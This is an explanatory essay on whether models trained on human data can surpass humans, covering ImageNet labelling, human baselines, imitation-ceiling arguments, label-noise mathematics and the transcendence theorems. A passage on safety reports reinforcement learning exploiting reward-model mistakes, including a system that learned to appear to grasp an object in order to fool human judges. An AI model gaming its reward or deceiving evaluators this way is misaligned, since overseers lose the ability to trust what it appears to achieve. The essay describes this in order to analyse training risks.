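# Can a model trained on human data outperform humans? Self-supervised learning, imitation and the evidence from computer vision

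## Training on human data: the terms and the measures

A machine-learning model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. For many of the best-known models, people made the examples. Chatbots start from text that people wrote, image classifiers learn from photographs that people sorted into categories, and some robots copy movements that a person demonstrated. People disagree about whether a program that learns by reproducing what people did can end up doing it better than they do. Some think it can't, because its data limit how good it can get, while others think it can surpass both the people and the data they produced.

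*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) traces the question back to the psychologist Paul Meehl, who in 1954 compared experts' informal predictions with those of simple formulas and found that the formulas could predict better. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg fitted a formula to the experts' own predictions, with no access to the right answers, and it still did better than the experts on new cases. So training a model to imitate people does not by itself prevent it from outperforming them. Whether it does depends on which people it is compared with, on which task and by which measure, and published claims often leave these vague.

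### Three ways to learn from people

In supervised learning, every example comes with an answer, called a label, which the model learns to output. For instance, someone labels a photograph of a thin grey dog "whippet", and the model has to output that word when given the photograph. In self-supervised learning, the model predicts one part of the data from another, so nobody has to add labels. A language model is given the words "the whippet chased the" from a web page and has to predict the next word, which is already on the page. An image model may have to predict a patch that a researcher has covered up. In imitation learning, the model learns to reproduce what demonstrators did. Given a position from a chess game between two people, it has to output the move the player made, whether that move was good or bad.

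These categories overlap. A chess imitator is doing supervised learning with moves for labels, and a language model that predicts the next word of human writing is in effect imitating the writers. The mathematics differs less than the data do, since all three usually minimise the same quantity, the cross-entropy. The model gives a probability to every possible answer (each class, word or move), and for one example the loss is

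loss = −ln q(y)

where q(y) is the probability that the model gave to y, the answer in the data. A probability of 1 makes the loss zero, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training changes the model's internal numbers a little at a time so as to lower the average loss over all the examples. If the same input turns up many times with different answers, and p(k) is the share of times that the answer is k, the average becomes

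H(p, q) = −Σ p(k) ln q(k)

Suppose there are three classes, whippet, greyhound and saluki, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for a photograph. The loss is 0.36 if the label is "whippet", 1.61 if it is "greyhound" and 2.30 if it is "saluki". If ten people label the photograph, and six write whippet, three greyhound and one saluki, the model's average loss is 0.93. A more confident model that gives 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 does worse, at 1.26. The lowest possible average is 0.90, which a model reaches by giving 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the same split as among the ten people.

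There is no term in the formula for what the dog really is. *Transcendence* (2024), a paper whose test case is chess, gives the general result: a learner that minimises cross-entropy perfectly ends up with the average of its experts' answer distributions, and if it then draws its answers in proportion to those probabilities, it never outscores the best of them. That sounds like a proof of the ceiling, but it depends on how one reads off the answer. Someone who always takes the most probable answer gets "whippet" ten times out of ten, from a model that learned from people who wrote it six times out of ten. If the dog is a whippet, the model has beaten its average teacher. If the dog is a greyhound, the model is wrong every time, and three of the ten people were right. (Models that output continuous quantities, such as the angle of a robot's joint, often minimise squared error instead, which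 likewise pulls them towards the average of the demonstrations.)

### How ImageNet got its labels

ImageNet, the collection of photographs behind much of the evidence on this question, is a good reason to treat the labels and what a person can do as separate standards. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how ImageNet's makers built the version that most researchers use, which has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images for checking models and 100,000 test images.

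ImageNet's makers searched several image search engines for each class name and its synonyms in WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. They added the parent category where that helped ("whippet dog") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Then they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check the results. Each worker saw the definition of a class, a link to Wikipedia and a set of images, and marked the images that contained such an object. Several workers voted on each image, and it was kept only if a convincing majority agreed. The number of votes needed varied by class, depending on how much workers agreed when at least ten of them voted on an initial sample. An image might need five votes to be accepted as a Burmese cat, but far fewer to be accepted as a cat.

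The search query had fixed the label before any worker saw the image. Workers could only confirm or reject that label, and they did not know what the other classes were, so no worker chose among 1,000 classes. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2020) calls this task CONTAINS and contrasts it with CLASSIFY, in which a person picks from several labels shown side by side.

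Checking a label is much easier than coming up with it. Most people with a definition and a Wikipedia page can check whether a dog looks like a whippet, but far fewer could name the breed themselves. Some of the knowledge in a label also comes from people who didn't vote on it. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) rate the dog labels highly because they derive from descriptions on the photo site Flickr, often written by the dog's owner, who presumably knows the breed.

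Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found 5 wrong labels, about 0.3 percent. They also had two people do the full task, choosing from the list of 1,000 classes after some practice and with sample pictures to consult. With five guesses per image, the first person missed the official label on 5.1 percent of 1,500 images, and the second on 12.0 percent of 258. Nearly half of the second person's errors came from not spotting the right class in the list. The first person's score alone became the human baseline for the claims of superhuman accuracy that began in 2015.

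The 0.3 percent figure is probably too low, because people who only have to confirm a label say yes too readily. When Tsipras and colleagues reran the CONTAINS task with many candidate labels per image, workers accepted some other label at least as often as the official one on nearly 40 percent of the images. When people had to pick the main object from a short list, they matched the ImageNet label only about 80 percent of the time. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimate that at least 6 percent of the validation labels are wrong. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) re-examined the whole validation set and put the share at about 12 percent.

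Part of that spread comes from differences in what counts as an error. The 12 percent includes the 3.8 percent of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes, and Volkov and colleagues revised class definitions as they worked. But some errors are plain, such as a photograph of a sidewinder labeled "Saharan horned viper". Non-experts can hardly tell the two snakes apart, so extra votes would not have helped. Adding voters cancels random slips but leaves the mistakes that everybody shares. The official labels are probably more accurate than almost any one person on dog breeds, though a child could label a photograph of a cluttered desk just as well.

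### Scoring an answer

Top-1 error is the share of images on which the model's first guess differs from the official label, and top-1 accuracy is 100 percent minus that share. A reasonable answer can count as an error. For example, Shankar and colleagues show a photograph with the official label "picket fence", in which the fence is in the background and a groom, a suit and a gown fill the foreground. If a model answers "gown", its answer is counted as wrong.

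Top-5 error is the share of images whose official label is not among the model's five guesses. The organisers of the ImageNet competition adopted it because a picture may show both a strawberry and an apple, and a model cannot know which one is the label. The measure is far too lenient when several classes are similar. ImageNet has five classes of turtle, so a model that recognises a turtle can list all five and be marked correct without telling them apart.

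Multi-label accuracy takes more human work because reviewers must first decide which labels fit each image. A model's first guess then counts as correct if it matches any of those labels. To build the lists of labels, three reviewers in Shankar and colleagues' study judged 182,597 separate predictions from 72 models. For those models, multi-label accuracy was a median of 8.9 points above top-1 accuracy and 7.4 points below top-5 accuracy. These gaps are larger than most of the human-machine differences in dispute, so comparing a human score on one measure with a model score on another doesn't show which is more accurate.

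The measure also depends on the reviewers' judgement. Shankar and colleagues found more than one valid label for 18.2 percent of the validation images. Volkov and colleagues, who listed every object that a viewer notices straight away, found more than one for 33.3 percent. A score based on one team's list isn't comparable to a score based on the other's.

### Whose score is the human score?

The human baseline is defined even more loosely. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined who the "humans" were in language tests where models had outscored them. On a test of word meanings, the human score was the average over four small sets of questions. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it was the majority vote of five workers. On a well-known reading test, the test's makers marked one worker's answer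 against other workers' answers. On a set of yes-or-no questions, people answered 100 items, about 3 percent of the test, while the models answered all of it.

Human performance on a task like ImageNet can be defined in at least four ways. The typical labeller's score is the average over the people who did the task. The best individual's score is a higher bar, and some recent tests go higher still. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose experiments, has at least two human experts attempt each task and counts only the best attempt, so the total may be higher than any one expert would manage across the whole test. A pooled panel combines several people's answers, usually by vote. Russakovsky and colleagues pooled more generously, counting an image as correct if either of their two annotators got it, and the error fell to 2.4 percent on the 204 images that both had labelled.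 A real panel would struggle to match that, since it would have to know which member to believe.

The fourth candidate is the label set. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) collected new human judgements on the validation images and scored the original labels against them in the same way as the models.

The scores below are invented. They are multi-label accuracies in percent, against an answer key that careful reviewers made afterwards.

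| | All images | Dogs only |
|---|---|---|
| Typical labeller | 86 | 70 |
| Best individual | 95 | 84 |
| Pooled panel | 96 | 86 |
| Original label set | 92 | 97 |
| Model | 93 | 90 |

Across all images, this model scores higher than the typical labeller and the labels, but lower than the best individual. On images of dogs, it beats every human score, including the panel's, but scores lower than the labels because the dogs' owners supplied them. Someone promoting the model could cite whichever comparison favours it, so "superhuman" means very little unless the writer states whose score the model beat and on what measure. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, requires any report with a human baseline to give the number of participants and their qualifications.

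Real results can be just as mixed. The best model that Shankar and colleagues tested scored 95.5 percent on the original ImageNet images, and their five trained labellers scored between 91.9 and 97.3 percent. The model scored higher than two of the labellers and lower than three. It also scored a fraction of a point above their average, well within the margin of error.

### Beating the labels and beating the people

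"Outperform humans" can therefore mean that a model makes fewer errors than its training labels contain, or that it does the task better than the best people.

A model cannot score higher than the official labels when they are the answer key, because the labels score 100 percent by construction. Showing that the model is more accurate than the labels takes an independent check, which is often unavailable. Xu and colleagues worked out what can be concluded without one. They distinguish a labeller's accuracy against the unknown truth from agreement with other people's labels. People who are usually right must usually agree with each other, so disagreement limits how accurate they can be. If the members of a large pool agree with one another on 81 percent of items, the average member is right on at most about 90 percent (the square root of 0.81). If a model matches the pool's majority label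 on 92 percent of items, then under a further assumption it is right on at least 92 percent, and so is more accurate than the average member.

The assumption is that where the majority label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the true answer than to repeat the mistake. This is a strong assumption for a model that learned from those same people, because it may have picked up the errors they share. The method also compares the model only with the average annotator, not with the best one.

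The second question is also ambiguous, because the best people who contributed to the data may not be the best people there are. Researchers call it transcendence when a model outperforms everyone who contributed to its data. A chess model trained on the games of club players could do this by playing better than all of them, and still lose to any grandmaster.

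## The argument that imitation stops at human level, and the replies

The case for a ceiling comes down to three steps:

1. Training rewards a model for matching its data.
2. The data show at most what the best people can do.
3. So even a model that learned its data perfectly would perform no better than the best people.

Steps 1 and 2 are the premises and step 3 is the conclusion. The argument assumes a perfect learner, so if it is correct, a larger model or longer training won't raise performance above human level. Part of it is certainly right, since a model that gives each answer as often as people did makes human mistakes at the human rate.

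Adam Gleave's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay for the research nonprofit FAR AI, compares ways of training AI systems to do what people want. Gleave rates imitation learning among the least risky, but adds that it "maxes out at around human performance". He gives no argument for this and doesn't specify which humans he means. The three steps of the argument only support a limit at the level of the best people in the data. Under that limit, a language model that learned from much of the internet could match the best surgeons on surgery and the best tax lawyers on tax. Such a model would already outperform any one person overall, because nobody is the best at everything.

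### Why the ceiling matters for safety

If imitation can't take a model past human level, developers need another kind of training to go further. The main candidate is reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts and training favours those that score well. People can rate a chatbot's answers, but not millions of them, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings, and use its predictions as the score.

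Gleave worries that reinforcement learning exploits mistakes in reward models. If a reward model overrates some odd kind of answer, training makes that kind of answer more common. He notes that reward models for language give high scores to some gibberish. Training can fool human judges too, as when a system learned to appear to grasp an object without grasping it. Even very strong systems have weaknesses of this sort. KataGo plays Go better than the best people, but Gleave's team trained an opponent that won 97 percent of its games against it, using less than 14 percent of the computing power that went into KataGo.

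Imitation has less of this problem, because the score depends only on how closely the model matches the demonstrations. The closest thing to cheating is memorising them, which Gleave considers fairly harmless. In a table he labels subjective, he rates the risk of exploitation as high for reinforcement learning on a reward model and low to medium for imitation.

The usual safeguard in reinforcement learning is a penalty for moving away from the model that imitation produced. Training then maximises the average of

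r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

where y is an answer, r(y) is its score from the reward model, π(y) is the probability that the model now gives it, π₀(y) is the probability that it gave it before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an answer had one chance in a million before, and the model now gives it half the time. The logarithm is 13.1, so the penalty is 13.1β each time. That discourages gibberish, which people hardly ever write. But an answer better than any person would write is also very improbable for a model that imitates people, and the penalty for it is just as large. So if the ceiling is real, a strong penalty keeps the model near human level, and a weak one leaves the reward model open to exploitation.

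This problem is more serious the more reinforcement learning a developer needs. If the base model already has an ability, further training only has to bring it out, which may take few human ratings. Teaching an ability that nobody in the data had would probably take many more. The developer can keep collecting ratings during training and correct the reward model as its mistakes show up. The reward model then only has to be right about the answers the model currently gives, not every possible answer. Gleave accepts that this helps, but he thinks a model may exploit new mistakes faster than people can correct them.

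Gleave also discusses a way past human level called imitative iterated distillation and amplification. A developer trains a model to imitate a person, lets it query copies of itself, and then trains the next model to imitate the answers the copies produce together. Every round uses imitation, but after the first, the data no longer come directly from people, so premise 2 need not hold. He rates the method's risk as medium, partly because one bad answer could spread through the whole tree of questions.

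### Human raters and scarce data

Later versions of the argument are more cautious. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) write that imitation on its own "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" across many important topics. Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, and Silver is known for his work on the Go program AlphaGo.

One argument for a human-level limit is that developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human data that could still improve a strong model. This is a reason to expect slower progress, but it doesn't show that progress stops at human level. Another argument is that the data can't contain theorems and inventions that nobody has come up with yet. That is true, but a model might still be able to reach them using what it learned from the data, as students use what they learn from a mathematics textbook to solve exercises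 whose solutions aren't printed in it.

Silver and Sutton's point about shared mistakes is harder to answer. A system that learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained the physical world through spirits, and one that learned from people 300 years ago would have used Newton's physics. More data from the same people wouldn't have helped. They argue that people got past these views by testing ideas against the world, and that an AI system would have to do the same.

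Silver and Sutton extend the ceiling to reinforcement learning when the score comes from people who judge an action before seeing its result. If an expert rates a cake recipe without anyone baking it, a system can't learn a better recipe that the expert doesn't appreciate. If someone eats the cake and reports how it tasted, the score depends on the result. Silver and Sutton call such scores grounded, and their other examples include exam results and resting heart rates. The ceiling they describe therefore comes from human judgement, in either the data or the ratings. They cite AlphaProof, a program for formal mathematics, as an example of getting past it. AlphaProof started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proving system, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

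Sutton takes a stronger position in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He says that language models learn what a person would say rather than what will happen. In his view they have no goal, so no answer is right or wrong for them, and human text isn't even a good starting point for learning from experience. Patel objects that a model trained to imitate people already gets some answers right, which gives reinforcement learning something to reward, and that systems built this way have won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replies that mathematics is a special case, because a program can work out the consequences of assumptions by computation but has to learn about the physical world by acting in it.

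The Olympiad result is evidence against Sutton's view that language models are the wrong place to start, but not against the three-step argument, which concerns imitation alone. Many people in the industry accept that imitation alone has a ceiling. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* describes the belief that pure language modelling won't lead to superhuman AI as quietly mainstream.

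Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that the limit slows progress but doesn't stop it. The article considers a possible future in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their own software faster and faster. It defines a "human-quality ceiling" as the best data that developers can easily get from human experts or from things that people have built. An expert's step-by-step recording of how to design an experiment is at about that level, and a good undergraduate's would be below it. Below the ceiling, developers can improve their data by filtering out poor material or paying better experts. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Above the ceiling, AI systems would have to make their own data, because nobody has better data to sell.

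Forethought thinks AI systems can get past the human-level ceiling, because it is often easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it. A system can also think for longer to produce a better demonstration than it normally would, and the next model can learn from it. This is the same idea as iterated distillation and amplification. The author expects a one-time slowdown at the ceiling and would be surprised if data problems made the process take more than twice as long. These are guesses, since nobody has observed the process. The author also calls the ceiling a vague concept and says the effect may be small, because data in many areas are already close to the ceiling and progress there may not have slowed. Much depends on how many tasks are easy to check. A computer can check a formal proof, but it may take years to find out whether a research idea was good.

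The article also discusses how models depend on the amount people have written, apart from how skilled those people are. Current models understand today's machine-learning techniques partly because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about them. If an AI system invents a new technique, no such material exists for it, and a single write-up by the system wouldn't be enough. The system might match human researchers on existing techniques but do worse than them on the one it invented. Forethought calls this a paradigm tax. A model could overcome it by generating many examples of the new technique in use, or by learning better from a few examples.

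### Prediction can be harder than writing

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, disputes the usual reading of premise 1. He agrees that training rewards language models, such as OpenAI's GPTs, for matching text. But a model has to do this by predicting the text, and predicting what someone will write can take more ability than writing it.

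Yudkowsky's simplest example is a list of numbers in which each line gives the product of two primes, then the primes. Someone who writes "8,633, 89, 97" can choose the primes first and multiply them, but a model that reads from left to right sees 8,633 and has to find the factors. That is easy with four digits. With many hundreds of digits, nobody knows a practical way to do it on an ordinary computer, though multiplying the primes takes an instant. Yudkowsky adds that a good predictor has to anticipate mistakes that the people making them didn't foresee. A writer may also spend hours on a verse that the model has to predict word by word, with a fixed amount of computation for each word.

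So the loss doesn't stop falling once a model has human ability. Yudkowsky's examples show how abilities that people lack could help a model imitate them. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* also makes the stronger claim that the training task is harder than being a human. A commenter objected that the comparison makes no sense, because human brains also predict their sensory input, and doing that perfectly would be just as hard. Yudkowsky replied that he was only answering the claim that training a model to imitate people doesn't push it to learn more than people know, and his answer to that narrower claim seems right.

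It doesn't follow that real models learn these abilities. Another commenter wrote that nothing shows that models of a realistic size, with a realistic amount of data, can ever predict text that well. A rough calculation suggests why rare abilities are unlikely to develop. Suppose that a billion words of text contain one line with a product of two twenty-digit primes. A model that can't find the factors has to guess the digits of the first prime, which adds about 2.3 to the loss for each digit, or 46 in all. Finding the factors would avoid that loss, but averaged over a billion words the reduction is only 0.000000046 per word. Predicting commas slightly better would lower the loss more. The model could also memorise the line, which lowers the training loss without any ability to find factors. Yudkowsky himself says that GPT won't manage to factor products of large primes.

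A model is more likely to learn an ability that helps it predict a lot of text, but even if it learns the ability, it may not show it in what it writes. Suppose that in some chess position, beginners play a losing move 70 percent of the time and the best move 30 percent of the time, and that a model is good enough at chess to identify the best move. When predicting a beginner's game, it minimizes its average loss, at 0.61, by giving the losing move a probability of 0.7 and the best move 0.3. If it gave the best move 0.99, its average loss would be 3.23. Always choosing its most probable move wouldn't help, because that is the losing move. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who knows someone so well that she can play them with all their mistakes. The audience sees only those mistakes, even though she is less error-prone than the person she plays.

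To get the better move, someone has to change what the model is predicting, for instance by presenting the game as one between grandmasters, or train the model further. If the model can already find that move, which the example doesn't show, a little reinforcement learning might be enough, and the danger that Gleave describes would be smaller.

Another objection, which a commenter credits to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, is that mistakes can build up in long answers. During training, a model predicts each word from text that people wrote. When it writes an answer, it predicts from its own words instead, and any mistake takes it further from the text it was trained on, which is a case of distribution shift. In an analysis of a chess game, for example, a model might write that a player has captured the queen when nobody has, then base the rest of the analysis on that capture and produce nonsense.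 So a model that is better than people at predicting the next word may still write badly over several pages. Mistakes don't always build up, though. In his interview with Sutton, Patel points out that models working on mathematics problems sometimes abandon a wrong approach and start again.

### Text records more than human skill

Another reply is that premise 2 is false. People uploaded nearly all the text on the internet, but they didn't produce all of it. It includes many games that Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player, played against copies of itself. A model that predicted those moves as well as possible would have to play chess at about Stockfish's level, so training rewards it for playing better than people.

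Reports of experiments and events work in a similar way. Yudkowsky notes that the results section of a scientific paper depends on what happened in the laboratory, which perhaps nobody could have predicted. This also weakens Sutton's distinction between what people say and what happens, because people often write down what happened. In the essay *Simulators*, which a commenter on Yudkowsky's post quotes, the pseudonymous writer janus argues that the limit on learning from a dataset is whatever can be learned about the world from all the data together, rather than the most capable demonstration in it. Janus grants that this information may be hard to extract.

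People have learned things from records that the record-keepers didn't know. Johannes Kepler worked out that Mars moves in an ellipse largely from the observations of Tycho Brahe, who believed that the Sun went round the Earth. This partly answers Silver and Sutton's point about shared mistakes. Even if everyone who recorded the data believed the same wrong theory, their measurements may show that it is wrong.

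But a model can't learn much from some of these records. If the outcome of an experiment depends on things that nobody wrote down, even the best possible predictor can only spread its probability over the likely outcomes, and greater ability wouldn't lower the loss further. Stockfish's moves don't have this problem, but Stockfish finds them by searching through huge numbers of positions, which a model that has to name a move immediately can't do. The model has to learn shortcuts, and lowering the loss doesn't guarantee that good enough ones exist.

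The Stockfish example is also compatible with the view that purely human data impose a ceiling. A model that learned superhuman chess from Stockfish would outperform every person, but it wouldn't be an example of transcendence, because it wouldn't have outperformed Stockfish. The example shows only that text from the internet isn't purely human data.

A weaker version of the limit also holds. Human writing is a very efficient source of knowledge because people have already made the observations and summed up what matters. To learn what people haven't recorded, a system has to collect its own observations, which is slower and more expensive. Progress would therefore get harder at human level, much as Forethought expects.

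### Extrapolating to a wiser person

A model trained only on data from people may still be able to outperform them. In a March 2023 interview with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, Dwarkesh Patel suggested that predicting the next word could at best match human performance. Sutskever disagreed. He said that you can ask a good enough model what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do, and that it might be able to work this out even if no such person exists. Patel asked where the model would get that insight, and Sutskever answered that it would come from data about ordinary people. To predict what people write, a model has to learn how their thoughts, feelings and ideas lead to their words, and it could then apply this to a combination of qualities that nobody in the data has. He thought this would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

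This reply can accept both premises. It denies that the conclusion follows, because matching the data settles what a model does in situations like those in the data, and a request for a wiser person than any of the authors is a new situation. (Averaging also breaks the step to the conclusion, in a simpler way, since it can cancel mistakes that people make independently.)

In that new situation, however, the loss gives no guidance. Suppose a model learns from chess games whose headings give the players' ratings, all between 1,000 and 2,000. It may learn that higher-rated players overlook fewer threats. If someone then asks for a move by a player rated 2,500, the model might continue the trend and play better than anyone in its data, or it might play like someone rated 2,000, the highest rating in the games. Models that behave in these two ways could have exactly the same loss on the training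 games, so training doesn't favour either.

Text poses a further difficulty because ordinary people have written a great deal about exceptionally able people. A novelist who writes a speech for a genius has to think of what the genius says. A model that predicts what comes after "the wisest woman in the world replied" may therefore produce what a typical novelist would write. Similarly, the Riemann hypothesis is a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and most pages with a heading like "A correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis" contain mistaken proofs by amateurs. If a model is asked to continue such a page, a mistaken proof is probably the best prediction. Even a model that could find a correct proof would need a prompt that makes one likely.

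Sutskever offered no experiment to support his reply, which he called a counterargument for why the limit "might not be quite so". In *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he describes 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expects another age of research from 2026. This is compatible with his reply, since a model might extrapolate to a wiser person after researchers change how they train it, even if more data and computing power alone aren't enough.

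## The mathematics of learning from imperfect teachers

When people pool their answers, their mistakes can cancel out. This idea is much older than machine learning, and most of the mathematics behind it is simple. The mathematics shows when a model can outscore the people it learned from, and when it can't, no matter how much data it has.

### Random mistakes

Suppose each image belongs to exactly one of K classes. As more people label the same image, the share of votes for each class approaches the probability that a labeller picks it. With enough labellers, the right class therefore gets the most votes whenever they are more likely to pick it than any single wrong class, even if they are right less than half the time.

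The easiest case is symmetric noise, in which the mistakes are random and every wrong class is equally likely. If a fraction e of the labels is wrong, each wrong class gets e/(K − 1), and the right class comes out ahead as long as

1 − e > e/(K − 1), which is the same as e < (K − 1)/K

If labels for ten classes are right 60 percent of the time and the errors are spread evenly, each of the nine wrong classes gets 4.4 percent of the labels. A model that learns these proportions exactly and picks the most probable class is always right. If only 20 percent of the labels are right, each wrong class gets 8.9 percent, so the right class is still the most probable and the model still makes no mistakes. The limit for ten classes is 90 percent wrong labels, because each class then gets 10 percent of the labels. For 1,000 classes, as in ImageNet, *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the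 Noise Distribution* (2022) gives a limit of 99.9 percent.

The mistakes don't have to be symmetric, and Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, let them vary by class and by image. If every image has only one right class, the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the true labels exactly when each image's right class is also its most likely label. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) calls noise that meets this condition class-preserving.

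The condition is stricter when the class can't be determined from the image. Suppose that among blurred photographs that look a certain way, 51 percent show whippets and 49 percent show greyhounds. If labellers call one whippet in ten a greyhound and never make the opposite mistake, only 45.9 percent of the labels are "whippet", so the most common label is now "greyhound". Zhu and colleagues prove that symmetric noise is the only kind that is safe for every such problem. It shrinks the differences between the classes' probabilities by the same factor, so their order stays the same.

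All of this assumes unlimited data. It also seems to assume many labels for each image, but most training images have only one. A model compensates by pooling the labels of images it treats as alike, so the votes on one image of a whippet come from the labels on thousands of images of similar whippets. The mathematics then applies to groups of similar images, and the result depends on how the model groups them.

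### What the mistakes cost

Wrong labels that cancel out still make learning slower. Zhu and colleagues measure this with a quantity κ, which, when the true class is certain, is the gap between the share of right labels and the share of the most common wrong label. With perfect labels, κ is 1. If labellers' mistakes leave every image with a gap of at least κ, the model's error above the best possible level shrinks roughly in proportion to

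(1/κ) × √(V/n)

where n is the number of training examples and V measures how many different classifiers the model could represent. To reach a given error, the number of examples has to grow as 1/κ². With ten classes and labels that are right 60 percent of the time, κ is 0.556, and the model needs about 3.2 times as many examples as it would with perfect labels. With labels that are right 20 percent of the time, κ is 0.111, and it needs 81 times as many.

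Zhu and colleagues also prove a lower bound of nearly the same form, so in the worst case no method can do much better, although particular problems may be easier. The nearly optimal method is to train as if every label were right. In practice, a large neural network trained this way often memorises the wrong labels. The theory rules this out by assuming enough data for the size of the model.

### Voting

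The Marquis de Condorcet published the basic theorem about majority voting in 1785. Suppose three labellers answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right 51.2 percent of the time (0.8³), and exactly two are right 38.4 percent of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority is right 89.6 percent of the time. With five labellers it is right 94.2 percent of the time, and with enough of them it is almost never wrong. Voting reduces accuracy when each labeller is wrong more than half the time. If each is right 40 percent of the time, a majority of three is right only 35.2 percent of the time.

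Independent errors matter more than the number of voters. Suppose that every labeller mislabels the same tenth of the images and is right on 88.9 percent of the others. Each scores 80 percent overall, but the majority can never do better than 90 percent. If all the labellers make exactly the same mistakes, voting does not improve accuracy. The table gives the majority's accuracy when each labeller scores 80 percent.

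| Labellers | Independent mistakes | One image in ten fools everyone | Identical mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 3 | 89.6 | 86.9 | 80 |
| 5 | 94.2 | 89.0 | 80 |
| Very many | Nearly 100 | Nearly 90 | 80 |

A vote among five labellers who share a few mistakes is less accurate than a vote among three who share none. Each labeller scores 80 percent in every column, so the individual scores don't show how much a vote would help.

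### Working out who is reliable

A majority vote counts a careless rater as much as a careful one. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate how reliable each rater is when nobody knows the right answers. The method starts with a guess at the answers, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate how often each rater gives each label to items of each class. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to raters who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

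This works because reliable raters agree with each other more often than unreliable ones do. If two raters are right with probabilities a and b on yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are independent, then

(2a − 1)(2b − 1) = 2 × (how often they agree) − 1

Suppose Ann and Bob agree on 74 percent of the questions, Ann and Cleo on 58 percent, and Bob and Cleo on 56 percent. The three equations have only one solution in which the raters do better than guessing, with Ann right 90 percent of the time, Bob 80 percent and Cleo 60 percent. A majority vote would be right 87.6 percent of the time, less often than Ann alone. When Bob and Cleo both disagree with Ann, she is still more likely to be right, so the best weighting follows her every time.

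The method fails if raters share mistakes. Suppose that Ann and Bob learned from the same faulty textbook, always give the same answer and are right 70 percent of the time, while Cleo works independently and is right 90 percent of the time. Ann and Bob each agree with Cleo on 66 percent of the questions. The same equations now give accuracy estimates of 100 percent for Ann and Bob and 66 percent for Cleo, so the best rater gets the lowest estimate. More questions wouldn't help, because the error comes from assuming that the raters make mistakes independently.

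Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove more generally that, for models that predict quantities, disagreements between several teachers show how their errors differ, but not the error they all share. Even where the assumption is reasonable, the gain may be small. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) reports that most methods of combining simple labelling rules barely beat a majority vote once a classifier is trained on the combined labels.

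### The transcendence theorems

*Transcendence* applies the mathematics of voting to models that imitate people. In its set-up, several experts each have a probability of giving each possible answer to an input, which could be a chess position or a question. Every answer has a score. For each training input, one expert, picked at random with equal chances, supplies the answer. The learner has unlimited data and can represent any pattern of answers. It achieves transcendence if

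R(model) > the largest of R(expert 1), R(expert 2), ..., R(expert k)

where R is the average score over the test inputs. The model has to beat the best expert on the test as a whole, though not on every question.

Under Proposition 1, the limit mentioned earlier, a model that draws its answers in proportion to the learned probabilities can't outscore the best expert it learned from. Such a model behaves as if it picked one of the experts at random for each question and gave that expert's answer, so its average score is the average of theirs. If three experts score 80, 70 and 60, the model scores 70. An average can't be higher than the largest number in it, so the model ties with the top expert only if all the experts score the same.

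The other propositions concern low-temperature sampling, which shifts probability towards a model's most probable answer. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 1, nothing changes. If the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 turns them into 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and a temperature of 0.1 puts more than 99.8 percent on the first answer. Proposition 2 states that sampling beats the best expert at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if always taking the most probable answer does.

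Proposition 3 applies even to a single expert, who gives the best answer most of the time but sometimes picks at random. The best answer is still the most common one, so a model that always chooses the most common answer never makes a mistake. One person's random errors can therefore cancel out without other labelers, provided that person labels enough similar examples. This is skill denoising, in which a model surpasses its sources by averaging out their independent errors.

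In Proposition 4, each expert is perfect on one subject and guesses on the rest. With five experts, ten possible answers to each question, and a test divided equally among the five subjects, each expert scores 28 percent, since they know a fifth of the answers and guess a tenth of the others correctly. On any question, the experts together give the right answer 28 percent of the time and each wrong answer 8 percent of the time. Sampling from those probabilities also scores 28 percent, as Proposition 1 implies, but always choosing the most probable answer scores 100 percent. Outperforming every expert requires a test with at least two subjects, because one expert is already perfect on any single subject.

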